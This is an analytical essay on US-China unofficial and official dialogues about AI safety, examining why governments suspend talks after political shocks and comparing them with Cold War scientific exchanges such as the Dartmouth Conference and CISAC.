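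These statements make IDAIS easy for outsiders to follow, but they do not show what the scientists argued about. The Shanghai meeting took place just before the city's World AI Conference, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes as having strong political backing and being a hub for policy dialogues. So foreign scientists were meeting in China at a time when the Chinese government wanted such visitors.

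### The other dialogues

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind the newsletter aisafetychina, counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety. Kimmel cited the figure in September 2026 without listing the dialogues. It is weak evidence about US-China dialogue in particular, because "the West" includes Europe. CISS, for instance, also runs a China-Europe series with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) covers the first four rounds of that series.

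At least three other US-China dialogues have discussed AI, whether or not Concordia includes them. The longest-running concerns the digital economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, convenes it with a Chinese partner, and the participants are former officials, academics and people from industry. According to the committee's publications, the fourth round took place on Zoom in November 2021 (*U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*, 2022), the seventh in Washington in October 2024 (*Consensus Agreement*, 2025) and the eighth in Beijing a year later (*Consensus Agreement*, 2026). The two sides publish recommendations that both have accepted. By 2024 the China-U.S. Green Fund had replaced a research institute as the Chinese partner.

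CISS also holds a Track II dialogue with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank. Their online meeting in April 2025 had one session on US-China cooperation and competition in AI and one on the spread of AI in developing countries, CISS (2025) reported. The Grandview Institute, a Chinese think tank, organises the third dialogue, on strategic security, with Inter Mediate, a British mediation group. Participants held their third meeting in December 2025 in Beijing, where they discussed how AI affects nuclear security, according to CUSEF (2025), the foundation that supported the dialogue.

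### Meetings and shocks, 2019 to 2026

The table lists the known meetings alongside the main shocks and the official AI talks. The pandemic and the change of US president are not strictly political shocks, but either could have ended a dialogue. "Undocumented" means that no published date or notice shows whether the dialogue met.

| Event | Official AI talks | Unofficial meetings with known dates | Outcome for unofficial meetings |
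|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 pandemic, from early 2020 | None existed | Brookings-Tsinghua: Munich, 14 February 2020; online, October 2020, April 2021, October 2021 and April 2022. Digital economy: December 2020; online, November 2021 | Moved online |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | None existed | Brookings-Tsinghua: online, 7 April 2022; seventh round, date unknown | Undocumented |
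| Chinese balloon over the United States, February 2023 | None existed | Brookings-Tsinghua: seventh round, date unknown; Milan, 29 September 2023 | Undocumented |
| Official talks in Geneva, 14 May 2024 (no shock) | Held | IDAIS: Beijing, March. Thailand group: May. Brookings-Tsinghua: Munich, 18 February; Bali, 16–17 June | Held |
| Trump's return to office, January 2025 | Channel ended | Brookings-Tsinghua: Venice, 7 October 2024; Munich, 13–14 February 2025 | Held as announced |
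| US tariff increases, April 2025 | None | CISS-Carnegie: online, 3 April. IDAIS: Shanghai, July. Brookings-Tsinghua: Dubai, 15–16 November | CISS-Carnegie and IDAIS held; delay to Brookings-Tsinghua undocumented |
| Dispute over rare earths and tariffs, October 2025 | None | Digital economy: Beijing, 28–31 October. Brookings-Tsinghua: Dubai, 15–16 November | Held |
| Official talks in New York, 20 September 2026 (no shock) | Held | Brookings-Tsinghua: Munich, 11–12 February 2026, the latest of the 14 rounds counted in June | Undocumented after June |

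The February 2025 round is the clearest example of the dialogue continuing. In January, Kahl told an audience that the dialogue had met 11 times and would meet again the next month in Munich, according to a transcript from Brookings (2025). Trump took office on 20 January, and the teams met in Munich less than four weeks later. Nearly 40 people attended, and Fu Ying and the new president of Brookings both gave speeches. The advance announcement makes this better evidence than a notice published afterwards, because the organisers would have had to explain a cancellation.

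The CISS-Carnegie meeting of 3 April 2025 took place the day after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs. It was already planned as a video meeting, so participants didn't have to decide whether to travel, and the tariff war had not yet reached its worst. The digital-economy round in October was a harder test, since American participants travelled to Beijing less than three weeks after Trump had threatened China with another steep tariff increase. But the two presidents were due to meet that week, so neither government had much reason to obstruct the visit.

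The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue met less often in 2022 and 2023 than its organisers say. Xiao and Zhu write that the teams kept up two dialogues a year "even during the lowest point" of relations. But the sixth round took place in April 2022 and the eighth in September 2023, so only the seventh can have fallen between them, and one of those two years had a single round. The sixth and eighth rounds were 540 days apart, so the teams must have gone at least 270 days without a round either before or after the seventh. Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the balloon incident both happened during those 540 days.

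Politics may not have caused the slowdown. China's pandemic travel rules lasted until January 2023, and the teams may have been waiting to meet in person again. Allen also resigned from Brookings in June 2022, for reasons unrelated to China, and the Americans had to find a new leader. Still, Xiao and Zhu themselves write in the same article that the discussions progressed "haltingly" because of growing strategic differences and falling trust, and the dates fit that description better than they fit a steady rhythm.

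The second long gap was the nine months between the Munich round of February 2025 and the Dubai round. The three previous intervals had been about four months each. The tariff war began during the nine-month gap, but there is no published report that the teams postponed a meeting. They had promised only two rounds a year, so they were not late by their own standard.

### The participants' explanation

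In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a UN conference, R. David Edelman said the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Edelman, a former US official who has taken part for seven years, thinks both countries fear that AI could draw them into a conflict neither wants, and worry that terrorists or criminals will use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

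This plausibly explains why people go to the meetings, but not why the two tracks differed. The American and Chinese governments had the same interest in avoiding an accidental war throughout the 859 days, yet they held no official AI talks. Something else must have made it easier for the think tanks to meet.

A better explanation may be Edelman's own point that governments have "total deniability" over the results of unofficial talks. His colleague Ryan Hass, who has led the project at Brookings, adds that progress is uneven, with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then a sudden advance. A think tank can accept fruitless meetings more easily than a government, which has to answer for sending senior officials abroad and getting nothing, particularly if its critics already thought the trip was a mistake.

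The conveners also credit discretion and neutral ground. *Laying the groundwork* stresses that the teams worked quietly. After the first round in Beijing, every in-person round with a known venue took place in a third country. But neutral ground cannot be essential, because the digital-economy dialogue has met in both capitals.

Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in September 2026, that American and Chinese researchers had fewer and fewer chances to meet directly. She wanted them to be able to take part without fearing later travel difficulties or political trouble for their employers. Three months earlier, she and her colleagues had written that Track II dialogues "continued quietly" despite the tensions. These statements can both be true if established groups survive while it becomes harder for newcomers to join or start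 one.

### How far the comparison holds

There is little evidence for a comparison with official talks, because the official AI channel had met only once before 2026, in Geneva. There was never a regular series of government meetings for a crisis to interrupt. Kimmel recalls that China suspended official dialogues on military matters, law enforcement and climate after Pelosi's visit, but none of these was about AI. Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of what they would discuss and achieve. If he is right, the channel may have lapsed partly because that meeting went badly, which could also happen to an unofficial dialogue.

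Evidence from the pandemic is also inconclusive, because it stopped both scholars and officials from travelling, and governments moved their own meetings online too. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams took about eight months to hold their first online round, which suggests that they could adapt, but not that they adapted better than diplomats did.

Breaks in official talks are also better documented than breaks in unofficial ones. When China suspends official talks, its Foreign Ministry usually says so and newspapers around the world report it. If two think tanks drop a meeting they never announced, there is no public record of it. Some of these gaps in the record are deliberate, given the confidentiality that Guest and colleagues recommend. Conveners also have reason to advertise success, since they need foundation money and government goodwill. CISS posts notices of rounds that took place, sometimes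 with "successfully held" in the headline. A dialogue that ended after two meetings would probably not appear in a later count.

Unofficial dialogue can look sturdier than official dialogue simply because there is more of it. If each of 12 unofficial dialogues had an 80% chance of failing to meet in a bad year, independently of the others, at least one would still meet in about 93% of bad years. A single official channel with the same chance of failing would meet in only 20%. But the real dialogues are not independent. CISS convenes the series with Brookings, with Carnegie and with the Europeans, so one decision in Beijing could stop all three.

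The fair test is therefore to compare one unofficial dialogue with one official channel over the same period. From May 2024 to February 2026, the longest gap between Brookings-Tsinghua rounds was 274 days, less than a third of the official gap. This is good evidence that a well-funded dialogue with experienced conveners can keep meeting after a government loses interest in its subject. The evidence does not show whether it could do so during a crisis like those of 2022 and 2023, when the same dialogue slowed down for reasons nobody has explained. Testing whether unofficial meetings withstand such a crisis better than official ones would require both to be meeting regularly when it began, which has not yet happened in AI.

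## Why do governments suspend official dialogues, and why do some continue?

Political crises have repeatedly stopped official US-China talks on subjects other than AI. Governments suspend talks mainly to show anger quickly and publicly while giving up little. The talks that continue tend to be too obscure for their suspension to work as a protest, or useful enough that the angry government wants to keep them. If obscurity protects a dialogue, unofficial meetings should be more likely to survive, but so should little-known official ones.

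### How a suspension works

When a foreign bomb hits an embassy or a foreign politician makes an unwelcome visit, people expect their government to respond visibly. Military action is dangerous, and sanctions often hurt the country that imposes them. Cancelling a meeting makes the news the same day, harms almost nobody and leaves the government free to resume talks later.

A government can also cancel meetings one at a time, which lets it raise the pressure gradually. In 1995 Washington decided to give Taiwan's president a visa to visit Cornell University. China retaliated four times in less than a week, the fourth time by postponing talks on nuclear cooperation and missile technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Halts Talks With U.S. Over Taiwan Dispute*.

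The audience for a suspension may include other countries. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, the Chinese scholar Qi Kai told Global Times that Beijing's response also aimed to discourage other foreign politicians from following her example. *In the News August 9*, a bulletin of the Canadian communist party CPC(M-L), relayed his remarks.

Once one side suspends talks, the other usually has to offer something to restart them. China had suspended arms control consultations with the United States for more than two years when its embassy in Washington told journalists in October 2026 that consultations were possible. According to Sputnik's Chinese-language service, the embassy said the United States had to create the conditions for them, above all by respecting China's key interests.

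A simple inequality describes the choice. A government suspends a dialogue when

*S* > *V* + *R*

where *S* is the value of the signal, *V* is the value of the talks it will miss, and *R* is the cost of reopening them, including the embarrassment of going back with nothing to show for the protest.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government is angry about a collision at sea. Cancelling the annual talks between defence ministers would make headlines around the world, so the signal is worth 10 on an arbitrary scale. Against that, the lost talks count for 4 and the difficulty of resuming them later counts for 3. The government suspends the talks because 10 is more than 7. The two countries also run a working group on radio procedures for pilots. Few newspapers would report its cancellation, so the signal is worth only 1, while the lost meetings count for 2 and the difficulty of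 resuming them counts for 1. Because 1 is less than 3, the working group keeps meeting, even though its meetings are worth only half as much as the ministers' talks.

A government can gain from reopening talks it suspended if the other side wants them badly enough to offer concessions. If it expects a concession worth 5 for sending its minister back, reopening changes from a loss of 3 to a gain of 2, and any signal worth more than 2 justifies a suspension. Americans have argued for years about whether their own officials create this incentive. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), a report for the US Congress, describes a debate over whether officials value talks with the Chinese military so highly that they give it leverage. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, expect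 American officials to have the same worry about an AI channel, since China has sought concessions for joining earlier mechanisms.

Nobody can measure these values in advance, so the inequality could explain almost any decision after the fact. But it does predict that in any given crisis, a government will cut its prominent talks and leave the obscure ones alone, which can be tested against past crises.

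May 1999 fits this prediction fairly well. On 10 May China suspended high-level military exchanges with the United States because American aircraft had bombed its embassy in Belgrade. A Chinese delegation that included military officers had arrived in the United States the day before to discuss air traffic control. According to Kan's chronology, it received a briefing at a US Air Force base on 18 May and stayed until the 20th. The officers may have stayed because they were already in the country when the order came. But the two militaries also took part in Hong Kong's annual search-and-rescue exercise in December, seven weeks before formal defence talks resumed.

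Obscurity gives an official channel only limited protection, because a foreign ministry knows all its channels and can put them on a list. In August 2022, three days after Pelosi landed in Taiwan, China published a list of eight countermeasures. Several of them stopped cooperation that few people outside government had heard of, such as the repatriation of illegal immigrants. Together these cancellations made a strong protest, though any one alone would have been weak. Unofficial dialogues would be harder to list this way, because some never announce their meetings.

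### Five shocks and the talks they stopped

The table covers the main US-China cases since 1999. Gaps run from the shock or the announced suspension to the first known return.

| Shock | Who stopped talking | What stopped | What returned, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | China | High-level military exchanges; consultations on arms control, weapons proliferation and human rights | Senior defence talks, January 2000 (259 days) |
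| Collision of a US EP-3 spy plane and a Chinese fighter, April 2001 | United States | Most military contacts | Maritime safety talks, September 2001 (166 days); senior defence talks, late 2002 (more than 18 months) |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | China | Eight forms of dialogue and cooperation | Agreement to resume climate talks, November 2022 (101 days); maritime safety talks, April 2024 (about 20 months) |
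| Chinese balloon over the United States, February 2023 | China | No announced suspension; a call from the US defence secretary went unanswered | No formal gap to measure |
| US arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | China | Consultations on nuclear arms control | No formal round by early December 2026 (more than 28 months) |

After the Belgrade bombing, which the United States called a mistake, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs demanded a public apology, a full investigation, a detailed report and severe punishment of those responsible. The United States postponed all official visits to China after violent anti-American demonstrations there (RFE/RL, 1999). President Clinton apologised, and in July the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the Chinese casualties. The payment alone was not enough to restore military contacts, which did not resume for another six months. In early November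 the US defence secretary said that China was willing to reopen them (Diamond, 1999, *China Hints at Possible Talks With U.S. Military*).

In the EP-3 case, the United States was the side that cut contact. The damaged American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. A Pentagon memo of 30 April 2001 set out a suspension of all military contacts. After the White House objected, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld instead allowed contacts case by case and ruled out visits by ships and aircraft. "It really wasn't business as usual," he told reporters. He made full contact conditional on transparency, reciprocity and consistency from the Chinese military. The Pentagon and the White House weighed the signal differently and compromised, whereas the inequality treats a government as one decision-maker.

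The United States also imposed the longest break in military contacts that Kan records. It suspended them in June 1989, after the Chinese army killed demonstrators in Beijing, and did not resume them until the autumn of 1993. Washington also ended a dialogue with Moscow on strategic stability after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Both China and the United States suspend talks, although China has done so more often in recent US-China crises.

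China's 2022 response to Nancy Pelosi's trip to Taiwan, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, "cancelled" three military channels and "suspended" five civilian ones, none of which had anything to do with the trip. The cancelled channels were talks between regional commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, and meetings on maritime safety. The suspended ones were repatriation of illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, cooperation against transnational crime, cooperation against narcotics, and climate talks.

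The arms control consultations were the easiest to give up because they had hardly begun. The two governments had held only one round, on 6 November 2023. On 17 July 2024 a Chinese spokesman, Lin Jian, confirmed that China had turned down a second (Liang, 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). Lin blamed US arms sales to Taiwan, which he said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, 2024, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*), and called on Washington to respect China's core interests (Wang, 2024, *Arms control consultations with US halted*).

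Arms sales may not fully explain why China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, points to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks as a sign that Beijing had other reasons. This is plausible because China has a much smaller arsenal than the United States and is expanding it quickly, so it has little to gain from discussing limits. A government with so little to gain from talks has reason to suspend them even if doing so sends only a modest signal.

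The suspension ended the formal consultations but not all contact. In February 2026 a US official said in Geneva that Washington had already held preparatory meetings with China on nuclear weapons and would meet a Chinese delegation the next day, according to TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva*. The Arms Control Association still dates the last meeting on nuclear arms control to November 2023, but mentions quiet encounters in 2026 about American claims that China had resumed nuclear testing. Then on 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement gave no steps for managing those risks, but Xi's own statement left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. China therefore appears to have relaxed its conditions, at least in public, and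 nobody has explained what it received in return.

### The channels that came back

The maritime safety talks that China cancelled in 2022 take place under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the two defence ministries signed in January 1998. The MMCA commits the two militaries to meet and discuss safety at sea and in the air. It contains no rules for communicating in a crisis, and Kan describes it as an agreement "to talk about talking".

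The MMCA has operated unevenly. The two sides held their first joint exercise, a search-and-rescue drill, in 2006, after eight years of talks. They held no MMCA meetings in 2007 and no annual plenary in 2011. After the August 2022 cancellation, meetings resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*.

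The MMCA has since continued through serious disputes. The two militaries met in April 2025, the month the tariff war broke out, and again in Hawaii that November, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. They met in Hawaii again in May 2026 and reviewed how well their crews were following the agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air. China's statement afterwards, quoted in Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026), still condemned American reconnaissance near its coast. The latest session was in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. The new US chip rule took effect during the session, but the two sides still agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

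China may not have suspended the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) talks in 2025 because it had better ways to protest US tariffs. It could respond with its own tariffs and with limits on rare earth exports, which hurt American companies directly. Cancelling a meeting of naval officers would have added little. A crisis over Taiwan would be a harder test for the talks, which China cancelled in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited the island.

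Climate talks resumed much sooner. Biden and Xi agreed in Bali on 14 November 2022 to restart them, during the annual UN climate conference in Egypt. China had won no obvious concession through its protest, but both governments wanted to look responsible on climate, and the conference gave them a deadline. Political change in Washington did more lasting damage to the talks than the Taiwan crisis. Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025, which left the two governments' climate negotiators with little to discuss.

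The US-China science and technology agreement has lasted longest. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in January 1979, and it stayed in force through the crises of 1989, 1999, 2001 and 2022. Government agencies arrange their own joint projects under it, so there is no annual meeting of ministers for a government to cancel in protest. It was vulnerable when it came up for renewal, which was normally about every five years. In August 2023, critics in Congress objected to renewing it because they said it helped China acquire American technology. The Biden administration extended it twice, for six months each time, then let it lapse in August 2024 while negotiations continued. On 13 December 2024 the two governments renewed it for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, which include AI.

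A government has to act to suspend a dialogue, but it can end an expiring agreement merely by hesitating to renew it. Elmgren and Koh want any AI incident channel to include provisions for renewal, as a sign that both governments are still committed. Judging by the science agreement, a renewal date also gives opponents a regular opportunity to end the channel or remove its most important subjects.

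### When nobody answers

Official channels can also fail through disuse, when a line or agreement still exists but nobody uses or answers it. The clearest cases are unanswered phone calls. The US and Chinese presidents gained a direct line in May 1998. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the Belgrade bombing a year later, and again after the EP-3 collision in 2001. The US ambassador during the EP-3 crisis, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew China's senior officers well from an earlier command. Neither the Chinese Foreign Ministry nor the military would answer his calls in the first hours.

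The two militaries then spent years setting up their own line, the Defense Telephone Link. The Pentagon formally proposed it in 2004, and China signed an agreement on it in February 2008. An American admiral first used it that May to discuss relief flights to Sichuan after an earthquake. The following March, the US defence secretary did not use the link when Chinese ships harassed an American surveillance vessel, so China is not always responsible when it goes unused. From 2013 American officials used it for routine conversations, partly to keep it from being only a crisis line. But Kimmel writes that in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called his counterpart over the link and the Chinese military did not connect him.

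China never formally suspended the link. Elmgren and Koh think that China made it unusable anyway by cancelling related military talks in 2022, as part of a broader show of displeasure. The link is also slow by design, because each side has to give 48 hours' notice of a call.

Chinese officials may have had another reason not to answer. Kan quotes an American argument that China deters opponents by keeping them uncertain, and so benefits when the US military understands less about Chinese forces. Chen Zhou, a Chinese military researcher, said in 2011 that Western militaries see transparency as the basis of trust, while China's wants trust before it will be transparent. If these accounts are right, a hotline can be a disadvantage to Beijing at the moment Washington most wants to use it. The junior officials who would have picked up the phone may also have lacked permission to say anything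 until the leadership had decided on a position.

Ignoring requests for talks has advantages over formally suspending them. A government that has announced nothing needs no excuse to return and can easily resume talks by answering the next request. Unanswered requests also don't appear in counts of cancelled meetings, so official channels may look more continuous than they are. In 2006, for example, the two presidents agreed to discuss nuclear arms, but a Pentagon official told Congress the following year that the Chinese military had not responded, so the dialogue had never started and there was nothing to suspend.

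### What keeps official talks going

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue from past cases that the two governments can sustain dialogues about shared risks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides see practical or strategic value in taking part. Their main model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), whose record supports the third condition better than the first two.

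The MMCA's regular schedule did not prevent a year without meetings in 2007 or a cancellation in 2022. A schedule does make neglect easier to notice and gives officials a reason to meet when leaders aren't paying attention. But governments that want talks also tend to schedule them, so regular meetings may be more a result of commitment than a cause of it.

If narrow talks are sturdier, as the condition about scope implies, the MMCA should have resumed before the broader defence talks after each crisis that stopped both. It did so only in 2001, when the two sides held a special meeting in Guam in September, more than a year before senior defence talks resumed. In 2000, the senior talks resumed in January, while the first MMCA meeting of the year, a planning session, was in March. After the 2022 cancellations, the broader Defense Policy Coordination Talks resumed in January 2024, three months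 before the MMCA.

Two explanations fit this pattern. The first is practical value. The MMCA exists to prevent accidents like the 2001 collision, so both militaries had a reason to use it then, whereas the embassy bombing and the visit to Taiwan had nothing to do with safety at sea. The second is which side suspended the talks. A 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, which Kan summarises, found that the United States tried to build military ties from the bottom up, while China wanted agreement at the top before it allowed specific activities. Consistent with this, the narrow talks returned first after an American suspension and the broad ones returned first after Chinese suspensions. Three cases are too few to show which explanation matters more.

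A dialogue also has to be useful to both governments, and the MMCA often has not been. Randy Schriver, a former US official, argued that China cared more about stopping American reconnaissance than about the agreement it had signed. At a meeting in October 2010, Chinese officers rejected the idea that a collision could be an accident and said that any future one would be the Americans' fault. A government that takes this view gains little from discussing safety, so it has little reason not to cancel the talks.

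AI may offer a better balance. Elmgren and Koh note that Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control" as a concern and that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Kimmel's poll of people with experience of official US-China dialogues is less encouraging. Of twelve possible topics for AI safety talks, respondents rated only two above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. Participants in unofficial AI dialogues were more hopeful about almost every topic. Those with official experience have seen more talks collapse, though that may also lead them to underrate a subject that worries both governments.

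Godek and Elmgren propose a standing AI Risk and Incident Dialogue in which the United States and China would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange routine information, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, and subgroups would bring in technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels, including the MMCA, would handle military AI in the physical world.

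Using the existing defence channels would save time, since officers already know each other through them. But in August 2022 China cancelled two of the three channels that Godek and Elmgren name, and did not answer calls on the third, the telephone link. Another Taiwan crisis could therefore stop the discussion of military AI when the risk of an accident is highest.

Elmgren and Koh recommend housing an incident channel in civilian agencies because they expect military institutions to be more sensitive to political shocks. China's 2022 suspensions partly support this advice. The climate talks resumed well over a year before the military ones, although five of the eight channels that China stopped were civilian.

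MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the AI talks to be a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls and includes both senior officials and technical experts. Such narrow talks would give each side fewer reasons to walk out over their content. They would do less to stop a government from walking out over something else, particularly when both presidents back the talks, as they do the SI Dialogue. Presidential backing persuades agencies to send people and share information, but it also makes a cancellation more newsworthy.

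Governments could limit this problem by separating the incident line from the prominent talks. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the line could sit within the new government dialogue or alongside it, and alongside looks safer. If engineers on both sides exchanged test messages every week under a separate agreement, either government could cancel a ministerial meeting in protest and leave the line open. The line would still work only if the other government answered, which years of routine calls on the Defense Telephone Link did not guarantee.

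## Did unofficial dialogues outlast crises in earlier rivalries?

Some unofficial dialogues outlasted crises, usually because both governments let them. One US-Soviet conference stayed in session through most of the Cuban missile crisis, and scientists from the two countries began a new dialogue on arms control soon after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But private status did not guarantee survival. In 1980 the council of the US National Academy of Sciences voted to suspend most of the academy's joint meetings with Soviet scientists. The main unofficial US-China dialogue on nuclear weapons ended after 15 years, when China stopped hosting meetings and the Pentagon stopped paying for them.

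### The Dartmouth Conference

The Dartmouth Conference is a series of private meetings, begun in 1960, between prominent Americans and their Soviet (later Russian) counterparts. Stewart, in *Six Decades of US-Russia Citizen Dialogue*, writes that Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and campaigner against nuclear weapons, proposed it in Moscow in May 1959 with President Eisenhower's blessing. Graham (1973), in *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to U.S.—Soviet Understanding*, credits Eisenhower with the idea and says he wanted private citizens to try out proposals that governments could later take up without losing face.

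The Soviet leadership also had to agree. Cousins proposed the idea to the Soviet Peace Committee, which answered to the Communist Party's International Department, and received approval in October 1959. Alla Bobrysheva, the conference's long-time interpreter, was convinced that Nikita Khrushchev had intervened personally. The Ford Foundation financed the first session, at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *US-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960). Although the money was private, top figures in both capitals had agreed to the conference before it met.

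Everyone attended the conference as a private citizen, but Stewart points out that "private" meant little in the Soviet Union, where law and practice put the state's interests first. Soviet participants could not stray far from official positions, according to *The Value of Dialogue Between Adversaries* (2015), an essay by a historian of the conference.

The third session ran from 21 to 27 October 1962 in Andover, Massachusetts. On its second day President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba. The participants impressively carried on, but the Soviet guests were already in the country, so finishing the meeting was easier than starting a new one would have been. The Chinese officers who stayed in the United States after the 1999 embassy bombing were in much the same position.

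The later sessions are a better test, and they came slowly. Only two took place between Andover and the sixth session, in Kiev in 1971, so at least one gap must have lasted more than two and a half years. That is longer than the 859 days between the official AI talks in Geneva and New York. Graham calls the intervals irregular but does not explain them, so it is unclear whether politics was the cause.

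The conference also continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, holding its 19th session in March 2015 and its 20th that autumn. Sustained Dialogue, an organisation that promotes this style of meeting, counts 142 three-day dialogues by mid-2015, presumably because it includes smaller working groups. That is more than two dialogues a year, whereas 19 full sessions in 54 years is about one every three years. Small working groups can maintain contact between full sessions and are much easier to reschedule.

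Stewart's book is a sympathetic account published by the Kettering Foundation, which had sponsored the conference since at least the early 1970s. It came out in 2021, before the conference's hardest recent test, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### The academy's vote in 1980

The National Academy of Sciences is a private body of leading American scientists that advises the government. In 1959 it set up an exchange programme with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, following an agreement between the two governments. Many university scientists hoped the programme would be largely free of government interference. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) explains why it could not be: the Soviet academy's institutes belonged to the state, US agencies helped pay for the exchanges, and both governments could block a visit by refusing a visa.

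Two events disrupted the programme within weeks of each other. Physics Today's *Sakharov exile triggers reaction in US physics community* reported that after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the State Department deferred all high-level bilateral exchanges and allowed working-level ones only selectively. In January 1980 the Soviet government banished Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and human rights campaigner who had criticised the invasion, to the closed city of Gorky. Sakharov was a foreign associate of the American academy. The Christian Science Monitor's *US scientist says exile will hurt US-Soviet flow* quoted its president, Philip Handler, calling the move "an act of deliberate bad will".

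The academy's council voted 10 to 3 to suspend all joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives for six months. The first event cancelled was a laser conference at the University of Arizona, to which the organisers had invited 20 Americans and 15 Soviet scientists. Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980) reported that some of the dissenters had apparently wanted a tougher measure, such as a year's suspension. The council later extended the suspension, which stayed in force until 1985.

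The State Department had already restricted official exchanges, which may have made this decision easier. But the council said it acted because its own members had repeatedly asked it to. It added that it saw "no long term national benefit" in adjusting exchanges to every political event. Members of an independent body can demand a protest that no official has ordered.

The academy's 1980 suspension did not cover individual visits, which it left to each scientist's conscience. These visits continued, although budget cuts at the National Science Foundation reduced their number in the early 1980s. The academy also exempted a new effort to discuss arms control with Soviet scientists, which it considered of the highest importance. It had set up the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) for this purpose that same year.

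The academy behaved much as governments do when they suspend official talks. It cancelled the conferences, a step that would attract attention, and kept the contact it valued most.

The suspension also did more harm than the council had expected, because it weakened the council's channel for pressing Sakharov's case. By 1985 the council had concluded that its links with the Soviet academy had withered and that it could no longer hope to help persecuted scientists through them. After considerable internal debate, it restored a broad programme of cooperation while Sakharov was still in exile.

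### Who gave CISAC permission

The American committee could decide for itself whether to talk to Soviet scientists, but its Soviet partners needed the Communist Party's permission, as top-secret papers in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) show. In December 1980 the Soviet academy asked the party's Central Committee to let it receive a CISAC delegation in Moscow. All five party secretaries who considered the request on 16 December voted in favour.

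As a condition, they required the academy to submit its delegates' names and instructions to the Central Committee for confirmation, once the party's science department and the Foreign Ministry had agreed to them. Soviet scientists who met the Americans therefore spoke under instructions that the party had approved in advance. The officials who received copies of the decision included the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov.

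Specialists from the American and Soviet academies of sciences held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first regular one in January 1982. By 2004 they had met 30 times, or about four times every three years. The National Research Council, which is part of the American academy, calls the talks a stable element of the relationship. However, its history doesn't list the meeting dates, so one can't tell from the total whether the two sides missed a meeting after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

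The National Academies now describe CISAC as having provided communication "when no other channel existed". The 2004 history describes the meetings more modestly, as a complement to negotiations between governments. The 2004 description is safer, but CISAC is still strong evidence for unofficial dialogue. The talks began when US-Soviet relations were very bad, on a subject that mattered to both governments, while the academy was refusing to start anything else with Moscow.

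### Arms control scientists and weapons laboratories in China

CISAC added a dialogue with Chinese scientists in 1988. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, wrote in a chapter of *Taking Stock*, edited by Roberts (2020), that it was still going. At 32 years, it was one of the longest-lived US-China dialogues on any security question. But Yao does not say when the two sides met, so the dialogue may have paused after the army's killings in Beijing in June 1989.

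A government programme on similar subjects did much worse. In 1994 the US Departments of State and Energy began arranging scientific contacts with China to support arms control. The resulting laboratory-to-laboratory programme brought together experts from the two countries' national laboratories from 1996 to 1998. It ended after a congressional committee under Christopher Cox alleged that China had been spying on American laboratories. Yao dates the end to 1998 and attributes it to the committee's report, but the report came out in 1999, so the allegations themselves probably ended the programme.

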